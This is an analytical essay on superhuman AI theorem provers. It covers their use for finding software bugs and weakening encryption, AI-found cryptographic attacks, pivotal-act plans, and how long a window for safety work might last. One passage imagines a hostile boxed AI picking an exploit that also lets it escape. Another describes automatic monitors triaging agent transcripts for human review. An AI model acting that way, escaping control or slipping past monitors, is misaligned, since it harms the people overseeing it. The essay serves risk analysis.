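People hope superhuman AI will cure diseases, invent materials, do most office work and give good advice. Most of that depends on facts about bodies, substances and people that nobody can yet write down completely. The part that can be fully stated formally, mainly mathematics, software and digital hardware, is probably a small share of the total. ARIA looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A benefit of £300 million is about 0.01% of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion, so matching those hopes would take a great many such applications.

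Formal methods can still contribute to the rest, for example by verifying the software that analyses a drug trial, but a prover speeds up only the proving.

Nobody can reliably estimate this share. Much of the value of verified infrastructure comes from preventing disasters, and preventing one attack on a power grid could be worth more than many ordinary applications. It is also unclear how quickly AI will get better at building models. Drug safety can hardly be formalized now, but an AI that could accurately predict how cells respond to new molecules might make it partly formalizable.

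However, such an AI would have to know a great deal about the physical world, and one that modelled political decisions would have to know a great deal about people. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that an accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence. One of the main reasons for thinking a theorem prover safe is that it can work while knowing almost nothing about us, and that reason would not apply to an AI that extended proofs to these problems.

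## Could a superhuman theorem prover be used to cause harm?

People can use a prover to cause harm even if it contains no information about people. The kernel, the narrow outputs and the sealed box protect users from the prover, but they don't stop users from harming others with it. A hostile group could use it to look for flaws in software or a way to break encryption. Even well-meaning researchers could use it to speed up the development of more dangerous AI.

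### When a proof attempt turns up a bug

A prover that tries to show a program is free of some flaw may find the flaw instead, because it has to cover every case in which the flaw could appear. Suppose a program averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, and stores each number in 8 bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255. An engineer uses an automated solver to try to prove that the average is never below the smaller number. The solver searches for a pair that breaks this rule, and showing that no such pair exists would complete the proof. Instead it finds 128 and 128. Their sum, 256, doesn't fit in 8 bits and wraps round to 0, so the program gives their average as 0. The engineer now knows how to make the program fail, and an attacker could learn the same thing by running the same search.

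Some searches find neither a proof nor a flaw because the program is too complicated for the prover. Finding a bug is also not enough for an attack. Many bugs only cause a wrong answer or a crash, and using a bug to take control of a computer takes much more work.

The work that Anthropic and Theorem announced in October 2026 exposed hundreds of bugs as well as producing the no-crash proofs. RBC-Ukraine mentions a counter that could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory, a vulnerability in the popular XML reader libexpat, and a logic error that let someone bypass a limit on loading files. Anthropic and Theorem were looking for these bugs to remove them, but an attacker could have kept them secret and used them.

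### Omohundro's two searches

In 2024 Steve Omohundro analysed how provers would affect attackers and defenders. Write B(d, a) for "attack a breaks design d". The two sides then need different things:

$$\text{attacker: } \exists a\; B(d,a) \qquad\qquad \text{defender: } \exists d\; \forall a\; \neg B(d,a).$$

The attacker takes the design d as given and searches for one attack that works. A prover speeds this up because a single theorem can rule out many attacks. If the attacker proves that nothing sent to one component can affect another, they can discard every attack that uses that route. Twenty theorems that each rule out half of the remaining attacks would leave about one in a million to try.

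The defender has to search over designs and consider every attack on each one. Omohundro thought reusable components with proofs would make this easier. If 100 programs each use ten components from the same set of 30, engineers need 30 component proofs instead of 1,000, plus a proof for each program that it combines its components correctly. He also pointed to proofs that cover many designs at once. For example, a proof that a programming language prevents memory errors applies to every program written in it.

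Defenders can also choose a simple design because it is easy to prove safe. Once they have the proof, even a more intelligent attacker gains nothing by searching for the kinds of attack it rules out. If both sides have excellent provers, defenders should therefore eventually have the advantage, at least for software with a good specification.

Combining components safely is difficult. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 large open-source projects and found 61 combinations of settings that weakened the protections that apply before a user logs in. In one program, one setting made clients prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting, meant only to delay that check, switched it off. The conflict went unnoticed for 21 years. Forty on/off settings have about a trillion combinations,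 which is too many to test one by one, but a proof could cover them all.

Cryptography has long relied on proofs of security. A commenter on the forum post *provably safe ai worldview and projects*, who had worked on such proofs, wrote that they often fail because the proof is wrong or because it uses the wrong definition of "secure". A kernel would catch the wrong proofs, but a better prover would not fix a wrong definition.

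### Finding flaws is easier than repairing them

Omohundro's analysis compares the attackers' search for flaws with the defenders' search, but defenders also have to get their repairs onto everyone's computers. If a program has 100 usable flaws and defenders repair 95, an attacker can still use any of the other five.

The essay *AI Safety Paradox* sets out a simple model of why cheap intelligence might remove this advantage. Suppose a system has N possible ways in, each costs c to find and close, and the defender has a budget B. Defence is complete when

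$$cN \le B.$$

If a system has 10,000 vulnerabilities and each costs $5,000 to find and fix, the defender needs $50 million to remove them all. If AI cuts the cost to $50 each, the defender needs only $500,000, and attackers then find nothing no matter how much they spend. According to the essay, superintelligence will probably make this kind of complete defence much more feasible.

However, the results of Project Glasswing suggest that intelligence is only part of c. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 issues. By early November Anthropic knew of repairs for only about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's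 *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in the public record.

The delay comes partly from checking the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. A failed proof could save maintainers some of this work when it produces an input they can run to reproduce the failure.

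Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Anyone who takes a month to install the update is vulnerable for nearly all of that month.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could end this race by making it affordable to prove that vulnerabilities don't exist. Galois specialises in such proofs, so it stands to gain from the argument. People would also have to switch to the proven software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption, cost and a lack of tools for older languages such as COBOL as three main reasons why verification isn't more common. Better provers may therefore make new systems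 much safer while old ones become easier to attack.

Defenders can remove whole groups of attacks without proving anything, by cutting outsiders off from code they don't need to reach. After Anthropic reported its findings to the OpenSSH developers, they released a version in which someone who hasn't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code.

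### Formal proof or general coding skill?

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, almost never built a working exploit by itself. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Attackers rarely need a proof that an exploit works, because they can test it by running it.

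Asking for a proof can still reveal bugs that an ordinary review misses. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, verified critical parts of its code, and its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) reports bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. A summary of the work, *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), adds that leading models often missed bugs in review but found them when asked to construct proofs in Rocq. This makes sense because a proof cannot be finished until someone deals with every awkward case, including those a reviewer might miss.

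The Anthropic–Theorem work required general ability as well as formal proof, because Claude had to understand existing tests and turn them into specifications before it could prove anything. A narrow prover that accepts only formal statements would need someone else to write those specifications. It would be more useful to attackers who already had a precise formal model of a program and wanted to find a deep flaw in it. For most attacks in 2026, a general coding model was more useful, so restricting only narrow provers would have hindered attackers very little.

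Ordinary testing also finds flaws that a proof does not cover. *who watches the watchers* describes an experiment in which Claude tested the verified Lean compression library overnight without knowing it was verified. The tests found a flaw in Lean's runtime, the software the library depends on.

### Encryption without a proof of hardness

A proof that software carries out an encryption method correctly does not show that the method is hard to break. Most encryption depends on one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result seems hard. Mathematicians suspect that true one-way functions exist but have never proved it (MIT Technology Review, *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption*, 2023).

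Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) describes five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo proposed in 1995. In one of them, Algorithmica, P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Decryption would be easy there, because anyone with the encryption method can check a guess by encrypting it again, and no amount of software verification would keep encryption secure. Most computer scientists doubt that we live in Algorithmica, but nobody has ruled it out.

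A superhuman prover might show that a fast way to break a cryptographic method exists, but this would not necessarily give anyone a usable attack. A program that Leonid Levin described in 1973 shows why. To factor a number, it runs every possible program in parallel, gives each program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks any factors they output by multiplying them. If a fast factoring program of ℓ bits exists, Levin's program also counts as fast in theory, because it is only about 2^ℓ times slower, however large the number being factored. But if the shortest fast program is 100 bytes long, Levin's program is about 2^800 times slower, which is more than 10^240.

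A proof that fast factoring is possible, but which gives no method, would show that codebreakers already have a program that is fast in theory but would take too long to ever finish. This would encourage them to look for a better one. A constructive proof would be more dangerous because it would contain a method, but even that method might be faster only on numbers far larger than anyone uses.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis claim means for encryption

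The claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates this gap between theory and practice. Refuting the hypothesis means showing that for every δ > 0, however small, some algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps.

OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions to satisfiability problems, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI says the model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean accepted it the next day. Impagliazzo and the other two organisers of the review wrote that their participation should not count as certification. They asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* adds that Anthropic reported an almost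 identical proof found the same day.

An algorithm can satisfy this definition and still be useless in practice. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(1000√n) steps is faster than trying all 2^n assignments only when n, the number of variables, is above a million. With 10,000 variables, it would take 2^100,000 steps, compared with 2^10,000 for trying every assignment.

Encryption adds another obstacle. An attacker can rewrite the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs variables for the cipher's intermediate steps as well as the key. If the formula had 30,000 variables, a new 3-SAT algorithm would have to take fewer than about 2^(0.0043n) steps, where n is the number of variables, to beat trying all 2^128 keys. Codebreakers have had subexponential factoring methods for attacking RSA for decades, and users have responded with longer keys.

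NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing WIRED's reporting, says that the result does not directly break existing encryption. Its immediate effect is on research that assumed the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Ramamohan Paturi, one of the hypothesis's authors, told reporters that research built around it would not disappear.

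### Schemes that AI did weaken

In 2026, mathematics found by an AI weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the attack in July. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that the AI model Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. For the smallest test version, the attack reduces the number of operations needed to find the key from 2^64 to about 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

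No production system relied on HAWK, so the attack did more good than harm. The same was true of Anthropic's other July result, an improved attack on versions of the widely used cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on mathematics that underlies two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Governments have begun adopting these standards as protection against quantum computers. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), NPR reported that three researchers called the attack completely impractical. It would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

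The result still affects which encryption methods people should trust. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which these standards use, and more in "unstructured" ones. A review group of leading cryptographers expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether it could ever threaten the actual standards. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the machines needed to run the attacks don't exist. A formal proof would therefore be valuable for this kind of attack.

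An earlier case shows that pure mathematics can lead to a practical attack. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, in less than an hour on one ordinary computer. According to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*, they used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, and Kani said his problem had nothing to do with cryptography. Someone using a prover for unrelated mathematics could likewise produce a theorem that helps attackers break encryption.

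Broken encryption can also expose past messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Updating software can protect future messages, but not copies that someone has already stolen.

### Would theorems speed up AI itself?

A prover could also do harm by helping developers build more capable AI. In a 2026 forum debate about using provers for safety research, one commenter thought this unlikely because theory had hardly affected deep learning in more than twenty years. Another argument was that safety should gain more from proofs than capability does, because developers can improve models by trying many things and keeping whatever works, while safety requires something that works every time.

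The first commenter allowed one exception, a method called muP. Training depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each step, and finding the best rate for a large network is expensive. muP gives rules for adjusting it so that developers can find a good value on a small network and carry it over to a large one. For the inner layers, with the common training method Adam, the rate falls in proportion to the layers' width. If the best rate for layers of 256 neurons is 0.01, the rule for layers of 8,192 neurons gives

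$$0.01 \times \frac{256}{8192} \approx 0.0003.$$

Another participant expected theory to become more useful. One example was singular learning theory, which studies how learning depends on the many weight settings that produce the same behaviour. A complete version might lead to training methods that reach useful settings much faster. A second example was computational mechanics, which studies the information a system must keep to predict what comes next. It might help researchers understand and steer a model, but if they discovered an operation the model couldn't perform, they could also build one that performed it.

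History supports the sceptic, although until now people have had to find the proofs themselves. A prover that settled conjectures about training in an afternoon would let researchers test many more theories. But they would still have to make realistic assumptions about data and networks, and a developer can often get an answer sooner by training a small model. A moderate speed-up therefore seems more likely than a sudden leap. The techniques used to build a strong prover may well advance general AI more than the theorems it proves.

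Using the prover only for safety questions wouldn't remove the risk. A theorem that predicts a network's behavior from its weights could help developers find rare failures before release, but it could also help them decide which designs are worth training.

### What the safeguards cost

Giving defenders early access lets them find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. Project Glasswing began by giving such access to more than 40 companies. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, welcomed it as a chance for defenders to get ahead, according to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026). In the same article, Nick Reese of New York University warned that a database of unrepaired flaws would be a very attractive target for governments and criminals. Slower repairs would keep those flaws valuable to thieves for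 longer.

The head start may also be short. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries expect the advanced hacking abilities that companies now restrict to become widely available within a year, according to CyberScoop's *five eyes alliance say advanced ai hacking models months away*. The same article quotes Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, as saying that governments are "buying time for our systems to become more secure". Defenders benefit most from early access when they use that time to install fixes as well as find more flaws.

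Developers can also restrict the questions a prover will answer. Anthropic does this for general models by blocking requests to attack software, with exceptions for approved professionals. Restricting a prover is harder, because an attacker can rewrite a question about a cipher as a 3-SAT problem that looks like an ordinary logic puzzle. A filter might also let through a theorem like Kani's, whose danger nobody recognised for years. Allowing only theorems from an approved list would be much safer, but the prover would lose most of its usefulness.

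Restrictions on using AI to attack cryptography can also keep defenders from learning about its weaknesses. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Stopping avoids creating a dangerous secret that someone could steal. But Anthropic's attack on HAWK is the only reason its designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because it becomes trustworthy by surviving such attempts.

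Delaying publication gives people time to repair a flaw. Software flaws are usually withheld for 90 days or until a patch is ready. Replacing an encryption standard takes years, though, and others may also know of the flaw. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reportedly disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, so if one company had kept its proof secret, that might not have gained any time for repairs.

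Companies can also cause trouble by staying silent. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, and Elon Musk repeated them while the companies said nothing. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026). Anthropic had at least shown drafts of its lattice results to outside cryptographers and the US government. On 2 December, three US agencies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). This reassurance was useful, but outsiders could not check it without the details.

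The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice attack also recommend hybrid encryption, which protects the same message with two schemes that depend on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing over the next decade and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real risk is probably higher, because a prover strong enough to break one scheme would be more likely to break the other. Hybrid encryption also requires more computation and larger messages.

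## Would putting effort into AI theorem proving first reduce the risk from AI?

A company that builds a superhuman prover and nothing more dangerous has made its own work safer. But other companies can still build general AI, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them could affect everyone. So whether work on provers lowers the overall risk depends largely on what competitors do in the meantime.

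### Three strategies

The most ambitious strategy is to build a narrow prover in place of general AI. This helps only if competitors also hold back, or if the prover gives its owners a way to stop them. Kosoy's conditions for a careful project would not constrain its rivals. Companies have shown little restraint even within mathematics. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group, but NPR reports that it will not advise the company on how fast to pursue mathematics internally.

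A less demanding strategy is to apply companies' existing general models to mathematics that matters for safety, which doesn't require anyone to give up general AI. It assumes that competitors will leave researchers enough time to find and use the results, and will adopt safety measures that require some sacrifice. It also requires access to the models, since several of the best results of 2026 came from ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released.

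Researchers can also prepare the definitions, specifications and tools that such work needs. This approach assumes the least about competitors, because a good definition is useful whichever company has the best prover. But if companies don't share their best provers, only their own staff can make full use of this preparation.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who works on alignment theory, considered whether researchers should help make provers stronger. He argued that a strong prover would speed up alignment theory and favour defence more than most technologies. But he also thought that an extra researcher would make little difference, because companies already had good reasons to build strong provers, and that discoveries made along the way would help with other AI abilities too. He judged the work "mildly preferable"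 to other AI capabilities research, but would not recommend it as a first choice to most people with the right skills. His point about companies hardly applies to preparation, because they have much less commercial reason to write definitions for alignment theory.

### The demand for a pivotal act

Some researchers set a much higher standard, asking whether an AI would let its owners carry out a pivotal act that removes the danger for everyone. Their reason is that making one company safe does little to reduce the total risk if many others are still developing powerful AI. Suppose ten companies are doing so, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If one company switches to a harmless prover, the chance rises only to 0.98^90, or about 16%.

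Yudkowsky's support for provers was conditional. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 forum post, quotes him as saying in his debate with Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could perform a pivotal act, "it would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture. In the real world, nobody has found a theorem whose proof would have such an effect.

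But help short of a pivotal act can still reduce the risk a lot. If new theorems allowed all ten companies to halve their risk to 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years would rise to 0.99^100, or about 37%. That is a much bigger gain than we would get from one company dropping out.

A defender of the pivotal-act standard can answer that the danger continues after those ten years. At 1% per company per year, the chance of getting through 50 years is below 1%. If the risk instead halved every decade, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 13%. Partial help is therefore most valuable when people use the time it gains to reduce the risk further, through agreements between governments or more research. The pivotal-act standard is too strict if such progress is likely.

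### Earning money and breaking codes

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to supply the missing pivotal act. Its plan has three steps:

1. Use a mathematical AI to earn $100 billion or more in fields such as finance, nuclear energy and materials science.
2. Spend the money on an international intelligence organisation that looks for dangerous AI research.
3. Persuade the people doing that research to stop, and build support for international bans.

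The author put the annual budgets of the US National Security Agency and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion could fund an organisation the size of both combined for four years. The AI would also help gather intelligence by attacking common forms of encryption and finding unknown software flaws. The author admitted having thought much less about how to stop the research.

One commenter said these were really two plans, one to get rich and one to save the world with the money, and thought a billionaire or a government was a more likely source of funds. Another warned that people would try to steal such a profitable AI. The author planned to keep it offline in something like a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

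The plan works only if people take the AI's products out of the cage and use them, so the cage would not preserve the safety of a narrow output. An exploit runs on someone else's computer, and a hostile AI could choose, from many exploits that work, one that also gives it a way to escape. The kernel would not detect this unless the specification ruled it out. To make money in finance, the AI would also need a model of how traders behave, so it could no longer be kept ignorant of people. A sealed box that returned only a pass or fail on a fixed theorem would avoid these dangers, but it would be of little use for stealing messages or trading.

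There may be less dangerous ways to earn money. A commenter on Hilton's essay suggested that some industries build and test prototypes only because mathematicians are slow and expensive. With a superhuman prover, a company in such an industry might go through dozens of designs a day for about $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each. The commenter could not name an example.

Having the money would not ensure that anyone carried out the rest of the plan. According to Hilton's essay, AI companies were already earning tens of billions of dollars a year in 2025, and they have kept building more capable general models.

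### The timing argument

A more modest argument for provers does not depend on a pivotal act. If AI becomes superhuman at mathematics before it can automate AI research, there will be a period when proofs are easy to produce and people can still manage general AI. Safety researchers could use that period to answer questions that would otherwise take them decades.

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* made this argument at the start of 2025, with roughly these premises:

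1. Lean provides an exact training signal, so AI will improve faster at formal mathematics than at most other things.
2. Near-superhuman provers will be available within months.
3. They will still be fairly poor at planning over long periods.
4. Safety theorists will then be short of good questions, not of the ability to answer them.

The author, an undergraduate, concluded that theorists had two to three months to prepare, and that they should agree on formal definitions and write 100 to 1,000 questions each so they wouldn't waste the first weeks deciding what to ask. One reader replied that the period could easily last several years, since there was little evidence that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had improved much outside mathematics and coding.

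A forum post of May 2026, the one that began the debate about whether proofs or concepts hold safety research back, gave a fuller version:

1. AI will be near-superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027.
2. AI is improving at mathematics much faster than at automating AI research.
3. For a while, therefore, people's ability to verify and understand AI will grow faster than AI's ability to do AI research.
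4. How much they gain from this depends on tools for writing specifications and getting proofs from models, and on organisations that can use them at scale.
5. Almost nobody is building what it would take to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics that helps safety.
6. If alignment is hard, guarantees are especially valuable, so people should take advantage of this period.

Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2, because a prover helps people understand an AI system only where someone has stated a precise question. The specifications in premise 4 therefore affect both whether the useful period happens and how much people gain from it.

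Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, rejects the idea of a clear gap. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he predicts that AI will improve unevenly and that companies will deploy it as it improves, so they will already be using powerful agents for important work by the time an AI can do expert safety research by itself. He also expects no single insight to solve the problem. Even when improvements exist, he points out, people adopt them slowly. Many systems still used MD5, a method for detecting changes to a file, in 2020, though researchers had known of its weaknesses since 1996. His objection weakens the case for waiting for a superhuman prover but strengthens the case for preparing, since a theorem proved in 2027 will help sooner if the software that needs it already exists.

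### What happened in 2026

Mathematics advanced at least as fast as the May post predicted. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September and the Riemann proof in November. The forecast of early 2027 looks reasonable or slightly late. The 2025 post's forecast was much too early, since theorists had about 20 months rather than two or three before the Navier–Stokes proof.

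Many proofs also came to require little computation. Even if OpenAI's failed attempts in October each took three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, the average for its successful attempts, each family of results took only about 32 hours, which is very little for an open research problem. But the hardest problems can require far more computation, as the Navier–Stokes proof did.

Hilton's definition of a vastly superhuman mathematician is stricter. The AI would have to formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, anything a human mathematician could settle informally in ten years. Nobody has demonstrated this, and more than half of OpenAI's main October results had no Lean proof at release.

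AI also did a larger share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its models perform. At the level called "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

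The index counts how much work has crossed a threshold, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks up to "leads" at once. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

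METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a more independent estimate after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the overall acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

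These numbers are uncertain. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so they may exaggerate progress in the rest of AI research. Outsiders also can't inspect a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

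### How long might the period last?

By late 2026, AI was settling famous mathematical problems but still needed people for AI research. The period that both posts predicted has probably begun, though the gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and in AI research is much less clear-cut than they expected. The table gives three dates by which the period might end, one of them from a forecast by the group AI Futures that the May post relied on.

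| What might end the period | Date | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully able to improve itself, on a naive extrapolation from METR's report | Before November 2027 | Under 11 months |
| OpenAI's target for an AI researcher | March 2028 | 15 months |
| AI Futures' median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher | December 2028 | 24 months |

The earliest date comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that the estimates could be wrong or that developers could run into bottlenecks. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Forecasters have also done badly. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

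The useful part of the period could end before any of these dates. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. People may also lose the ability to manage general AI sooner. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. According to Raj, automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. Fifty may be enough if the monitors rank the worst cases correctly, but people are already relying on AI to decide which transcripts they review.

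Better provers may not lengthen the period, and training general models harder on mathematics could end it sooner, because the models that lead in mathematics also speed up AI research. Hilton deliberately left this feedback out of the forecast that superhuman mathematics could come years before broad automation. A commenter replied that an AI far above human level on tasks that are easy to check could do much of the coding in AI research, and that fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast.

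Slowing general AI would lengthen the time available more reliably. If AI is progressing at twice its old pace and one year remains, returning to the old pace would turn that year into two. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

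### The missing definitions

After writing *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, its author spent a few weeks learning Lean to start on the question bank. The author never started it because Lean users had not yet formalized most of the concepts in the questions, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria. The author began defining them, but the project soon grew too large for one student to continue after winter break.

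Some of these definitions are short. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice:

```lean
def IsNash {P : Type} [DecidableEq P] {A : P → Type}
    (payoff : P → (∀ p, A p) → ℝ) (s : ∀ p, A p) : Prop :=
  ∀ (p : P) (a : A p), payoff p (Function.update s p a) ≤ payoff p s
```

Here P is the set of players, A_p is the set of choices open to player p, and s lists everyone's choices. The condition is that no player p can raise their payoff by switching to another choice a.

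But this definition would mislead someone who wanted to use John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one player could always do better by switching, so no s satisfies the definition. Nash's theorem allows players to choose at random, so a useful library also needs probabilities over choices and average payoffs. Researchers have to settle many such details before they can trust an answer about, say, whether two AI systems would cooperate.

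This kind of preparation has become easier since 2025. General models can now write Lean definitions in bulk, and Levine's list is roughly the kind of public question bank the student wanted. People still have to check that the definitions capture the intended concepts, but they can start now, without waiting for better provers or for any company to slow down.

### Who pays for the work?

The May 2026 post put total investment in the organisations its author knew of at about $105–145 million. This is a rough guess because it came from a language model. The largest part, $79 million, was for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme and matches ARIA's own figure of £59 million at about $1.34 to the pound. The post gave no source for the remaining $26–66 million. The other organisations were Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the no-crash proofs, Fulcrum, which works on getting the best performance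 out of models, and a project on specifications that Convergent was incubating.

The companies that build provers and verify code have raised more. The 2026 funding rounds of Axiom, &Truth and Sequent total about $272 million. Their investors are mostly funding products the companies can sell, such as tools that check software. These tools may make computers safer, but building them doesn't require anyone to write a theorem about alignment.

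Much of the work on such theorems comes from small groups, such as ARC and the academics around Levine. The May post suggested that they were short of people and organisations more than money, and predicted that philanthropists would soon have $37–100 billion a year to give away. Some mathematicians are moving into the field. In July, while accepting a prize often compared to the Nobel, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Working inside a company may also give researchers access to provers that outsiders can't use.

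Those researchers also need computing. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research, or about 12% of the part that AI carried out. Those figures cover all safety work, not just proofs, and Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less computing than training large models. Barak wants companies to always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing to safety, rather than saving the effort for later. Safety researchers would then get more computing as AI research grew, whether or not mathematics stayed ahead.
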